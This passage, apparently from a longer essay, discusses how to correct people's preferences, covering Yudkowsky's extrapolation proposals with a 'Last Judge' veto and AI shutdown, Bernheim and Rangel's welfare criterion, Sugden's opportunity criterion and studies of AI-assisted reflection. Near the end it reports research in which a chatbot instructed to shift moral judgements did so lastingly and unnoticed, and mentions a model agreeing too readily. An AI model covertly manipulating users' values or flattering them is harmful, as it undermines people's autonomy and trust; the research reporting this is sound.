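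### Trying again, and saying no

If the first procedure gave no sensible answer, the programmers would want to try another. Yudkowsky fears that they would keep trying until they liked the answer, so he would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Nadia's friend would have four bits, because he chooses among sixteen combinations.

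A limit of three bits leaves the programmers little control over a plan for the whole future, since there are so many possible plans. It would protect Nadia much less, because she has only two options. If two procedures give her different answers, choosing one of them decides the result and takes only one bit.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. According to Arbital, an undetected fault could be disastrous if nobody looks, but programmers who look may be tempted to replace an outcome they dislike, as the ancient Greeks might have done if they had built the machine and found too few glorious deaths in its outcome. The Last Judge could stop the machine but couldn't choose a different outcome.

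Even so, the judge's values matter. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us, just as modern America would have horrified most people in 1800, including many abolitionists. A judge might therefore reject moral progress if he trusts his horror, or let through a real disaster if he ignores it.

Arbital therefore suggests having extrapolated versions of people do the checking. The AI would first work out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then ask whether extrapolated versions of the project's contributors would accept the result. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors could not rewrite the answer in detail, but they would still have a veto that nobody else has. The method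 also makes some concern for others a condition of being counted in the second attempt.

### Stopping at what the person would accept

People who help their friends have no such methods, and Yudkowsky's simpler rule for them is to go no further than the friend would readily agree to. His reasons are that we are bad at predicting what others would want and that we have evolved a strong urge to interfere in their lives for their own good. The choice architects who removed impatient options from strangers' choices seem to have had that urge.

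The rule works well for Nadia. Her friend can tell her that the local care homes are better than she thinks and expect her to accept the correction. He can also argue with her about staying, but he can't claim that she really wants to stay on the grounds that she would come to see this after a year of reflection.

The rule works less well for Huckleberry Finn. Huck would not readily agree that nobody can own Jim, so a friend who followed the rule could not say that Huck's real wish was to protect Jim. The friend could refuse to help hand Jim over, but would have to give his own moral reasons. The rule stops people from passing off their values as someone else's, but it also rules out some corrections that would be right. The friend must still judge what "readily" means and how hard he may press his case.

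Yudkowsky makes exceptions to the rule for parents and children, and does not apply it to very powerful machines. He imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred tells it to stop answering back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

Yudkowsky proposes a different limit for a powerful AI, which should give more weight to warnings than to instructions from our extrapolated selves. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The stranger and less certain the extrapolated wish, the more this difference should matter. If an answer is too uncertain or self-contradictory,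 the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

Treating warnings and instructions differently makes sense when there are many possible futures. If there are a hundred, a mistaken warning against one still leaves ninety-nine, while a mistaken instruction to pursue one rules out all the others. But this reasoning fails when there are only two, because a warning against one is also an instruction to pursue the other. "Don't leave your father" means Nadia should stay, and "don't give up the post" means she should go. Her friend would have to decide which option counts as leaving things alone, and could reasonably choose either.

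Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsiders putting such rules into the starting procedure. If large changes need very wide agreement, people may be unable to correct the programmers' first attempt. He suggests the rules may belong instead in the world that people eventually choose.

### Asking the person to confirm the correction

In the reconsideration experiments, participants, rather than the researchers, decided which of two conflicting choices was the mistake, or that neither was. The researchers still chose which conflicts to show and how to describe them.

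Deciding when to ask is harder, because Nadia's view of losing her guilt depends on whether she has seen the film. If her friend asks only afterwards, the correction itself can make her approve of it, as brainwashing would. But if he asks only beforehand, she has to judge a change she doesn't yet understand.

The extrapolator could ask a person both before and after a change, and act only if she approves both times. That would rule out brainwashing, as long as she understood what she was agreeing to, but it would also rule out some changes that people resist at first and later value. For example, a man who sees no point in becoming more sympathetic would refuse when first asked. Whether to ask before, after or both times therefore depends on how much we value protecting people as they are compared with helping them grow.

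### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Instead of asking a person about her conflicting choices, an economist can set them aside and rely on the rest. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, worked out how to do this. They describe each choice situation by two things:

- *X*, the set of options available.
- *d*, any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist doesn't think should affect which option is better, such as the order of a list.

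They write what the person would choose as *C*(*X*, *d*), and let *G* stand for all the situations the economist is willing to learn from. Then *x* is better for her than *y* if

*y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *x* and *y* are both available

By this criterion, *x* is better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have had *x*. Suppose Joe's canteen also has a stale roll on the counter. He takes fruit when the fruit is nearest and cake when the cake is nearest, and never takes the roll if he can have either. Fruit and cake are then both better for him than the roll, but neither ranks above the other, so the criterion gives the canteen no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other for Joe's sake.

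The criterion can't rank options in a circle, even if a person's choices form one. Suppose a woman chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. If each choice held in every situation, she could take nothing from a bowl containing all three, because for each fruit there would be another that she always chose over it. But she does take something, say the apple. She has now chosen the apple when she could have had the cherry, and the cherry when she could have had the apple, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It still ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the cherry.

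Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice in *G*, which means ranking an option someone willingly chose as worse for her than another she could have had.

The criterion therefore can't settle the dispute over the woman who plans to go to the gym and then stays on the sofa, since her choices don't show which side is right. Bernheim and Rangel note that some would discard her later choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would discard the earlier one because people only fully appreciate a pleasure when it is in front of them.

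A single contrary choice is enough to stop Bernheim and Rangel's criterion from ranking one option above another. If a man picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical electricity tariffs 999 times and the more expensive one once, when he is half asleep, the criterion can't rank the cheaper one higher unless someone excludes that one choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if economists drew on choices from every conceivable situation, conflicts might be so common that choices would be almost useless as a guide. They therefore have to leave some situations out, particularly ones that confuse or manipulate people.

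Bernheim and Rangel also have to decide which features belong to the option and which belong to *d*, the circumstances of the choice. If every detail were part of the option, no option would ever come up twice, so one choice could never conflict with another. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red when an official picks it for you, so its colour is part of the option. The fact that you chose it yourself on a Tuesday would change, so it belongs to *d*. They treat hunger as part of the experience, so wanting a Mars bar when hungry and an apple when full need not be a conflict. They admit other economists may draw the line elsewhere, but say their method at least shows where such disagreements begin.

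### What counts as a mistake

Bernheim later proposed a test for when to discard a choice. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) explains that, under this test, a choice can be discarded only if the person pictured her options in a way that contradicted the information she had and would have chosen differently without that error. The test is meant to identify mistakes about how to achieve her goals without questioning the goals themselves.

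Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, accepts that this works in simple cases. His paper *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* repeats Bernheim's example of Norma, who learns that a yellow box contains pears and a red one contains apples. She later misremembers and picks the yellow box, expecting bananas, so like Fred she is mistaken about what is in a box. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one.

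His harder case comes from an experiment on compound interest by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi. Suppose Norma can invest $100 for ten years at 7 per cent a year, leaving the interest in the account. She would end up with 100 × 1.07¹⁰, or about $197. In one question, she sees only the interest rate and says the investment is worth $100 to her today. In another, she sees only the final $197 and says it is worth $120. Her answers conflict, because the two investments are the same.

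If Norma turns out not to understand compound interest, the experimenters discard her answer about the rate and treat $120 as correct. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same payments, and neither is the true one. Norma may never have tried to calculate the final sum, so she may not have miscalculated it. In his view, the experimenters have inferred from her not knowing some mathematics that her everyday decisions are mistaken.

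That seems too strong if Norma is saving for something with a price. She will pay for it in dollars, so the final sum matters to her in a way that the rate does not, and most people in her position would probably want to know it. But this depends on what she is saving for, which we can't tell from her two answers. The method avoids changing her goals only if the economist has guessed correctly how she thinks about money. It would be safer to show her that the investments are identical and let her choose a value.

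### Protecting opportunities instead

Sugden would rather not correct preferences at all. He proposes comparing the sets of options that people have. He counts someone as better off whenever she gains options without losing any, whatever she then chooses and whether or not her choices are consistent.

He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 75 you will want to take a cruise, pay for care, help your children buy a house or leave money to stray dogs. You can still see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can tell you so without deciding what matters in your life. Sugden addresses citizens thinking about what they want from markets and governments, not an official deciding what is good for them. In an earlier paper, *The opportunity criterion*, he models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers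 who are not rational, and shows that the economy meets his standard in equilibrium. His case for markets therefore doesn't depend on shoppers having consistent preferences.

Sugden's approach avoids deciding which choices are mistakes, but it still relies on the judgement that more options are always in a person's interest. Some people would reject that judgement for themselves. The Philippine savers who locked up their money wanted to lose an option for a while. Sugden could reply that a locked account is an extra opportunity, and for them it was. But that reply doesn't help someone who would prefer the shop by her office to stop selling cigarettes, because she can't give up only her own access.

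In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden tries to do without absolute moral values, but his proposal rests on the claim that each person is the final authority on her own interests. Richard Godden, in a review of the book, thinks many readers will regard that claim as a moral value. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it makes too little use of what psychologists know.

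The proposal is also hard to apply when neither set of options contains the other, a problem that Crettez (2023) examines in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*. Suppose Nadia's hospital lets its nurses choose between two years abroad and full-time work at home. A new manager would replace these options with one year abroad and part-time work at home. Each policy offers two options, so counting them doesn't show which gives Nadia more opportunity. To compare the policies, someone has to judge which options are worth having. Sugden has since extended one of his criteria to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide.

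Thoma agrees with much of the attack on hidden, perfectly consistent preferences but thinks it gives up too much. As in the London School of Economics essay on vague desires, Thoma treats choices as evidence of what a person basically wants from the options. If Joe's desires are too vague to rank cake against fruit, Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave the two unranked, and economists can still rank the options where his choices agree.

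Sugden replies that what matters to people may be as changeable as what they choose. Joe might care mainly about his health when he has just walked past a gym, and mainly about taste when he can smell the cake. Thoma's reading can allow for some of this, because the criterion would just apply to fewer choices. It would still apply to the stale roll, for example, which Joe never wants. It would become useless only if people's concerns changed so much that few of their choices ever agreed, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they do.

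Thoma raises a different worry, that Bernheim and Rangel's approach still allows an economist to overrule people's choice of means. If we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is good for them, we need a reason not to defer when they are wrong about how to get it. Whether we have one depends on why we defer. If we defer because it is hard to know what is good for another person, an economist can still correct a mistake about compound interest, where the economist clearly knows more, but there is much less reason to correct it if we defer out of respect for people's right to run their own lives.

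### Reflection with the help of an AI system

Several recent projects use AI to help people reflect, but let them draw their own conclusions. One motive is that it is hard to learn from behaviour what people want to want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that the systems that choose what we see online can't infer such wishes from clicks. It quotes Schuster and Lazar's example of someone who keeps opening articles about what a forgotten celebrity looks like now, but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does. To respect that preference, a system would have to ask about it. *Recommended Selves* adds that the system should also explain why it shows people what it does.

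*Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that asks users about their preferences. If a user watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, the system suggests a rule to avoid such clips. She can accept the rule without leaving the feed and edit it later on a page that lists all her rules. The system also shows her summaries of what she has been watching. The user decides whether to accept a rule, but the designers chose to ask her just after a dislike. If the system asked after a clip that made her laugh, she might create the opposite rule.

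Asking people what they want can also influence their answers. In the study behind *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a system interviewed people about the feed they wanted and then built it. Participants often adopted, edited or reacted against the system's suggestions, and the paper concludes that people frequently construct their preferences during such a conversation. It recommends letting them mark an answer as tentative and revise it after seeing examples. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the similar view that people form preferences through reflection. It uses a language model to lead each user through a dialogue about their values, and the dialogue then helps to determine how an AI agent should behave. If that view is right, the choice of model and questions will affect the preferences people form.

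Two experiments suggest how large this influence could be. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, all given the same instructions to act as a thinking partner. Earlier studies had shown that a model that favours one side can move people towards it. These conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. Even a small shift of that kind could matter for Nadia, who is weighing her career against her father, and it might happen in the conversation meant to help her decide impartially.

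In the other experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient. The shifts ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations just after the conversations, and from 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The control chatbot produced no change. Participants did not notice that the persuasive chatbot was trying to change their minds, and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

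This study was small, but it weakens the natural assumption that a lasting correction has revealed what someone really wants. If a chatbot can plant a moral judgement that grows stronger over two weeks, lasting approval doesn't show that the judgement was the person's own. Having the person discuss the question with several assistants that lean different ways would be a more informative test.

Asking people to look back at an AI's advice may help some of them resist it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants reassessed a language model's answers some time after receiving them, using records of their web browsing to recall what they had been thinking. One participant became more aware that the model tended to agree too readily, and began to treat its answers more critically. Others reported little effect, including one who did not find one day's questions very thought-provoking.

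Such tools are particularly useful to people in the position of Nadia's father, who need to record their wishes while they can still explain them. *PreCare* (2025) describes a system for advance care planning, in which people set out the medical care they would want if they could no longer decide. Participants tried it with and without AI assistants. They wrote significantly more with the assistants, and preferred that version for exploring their values, understanding their options and feeling confident in their decisions. These ratings show that people liked the help, but not whether they would endorse what they wrote if they reread it a year later. Two participants preferred to work without the assistants, partly because this left more room for a conversation with themselves.
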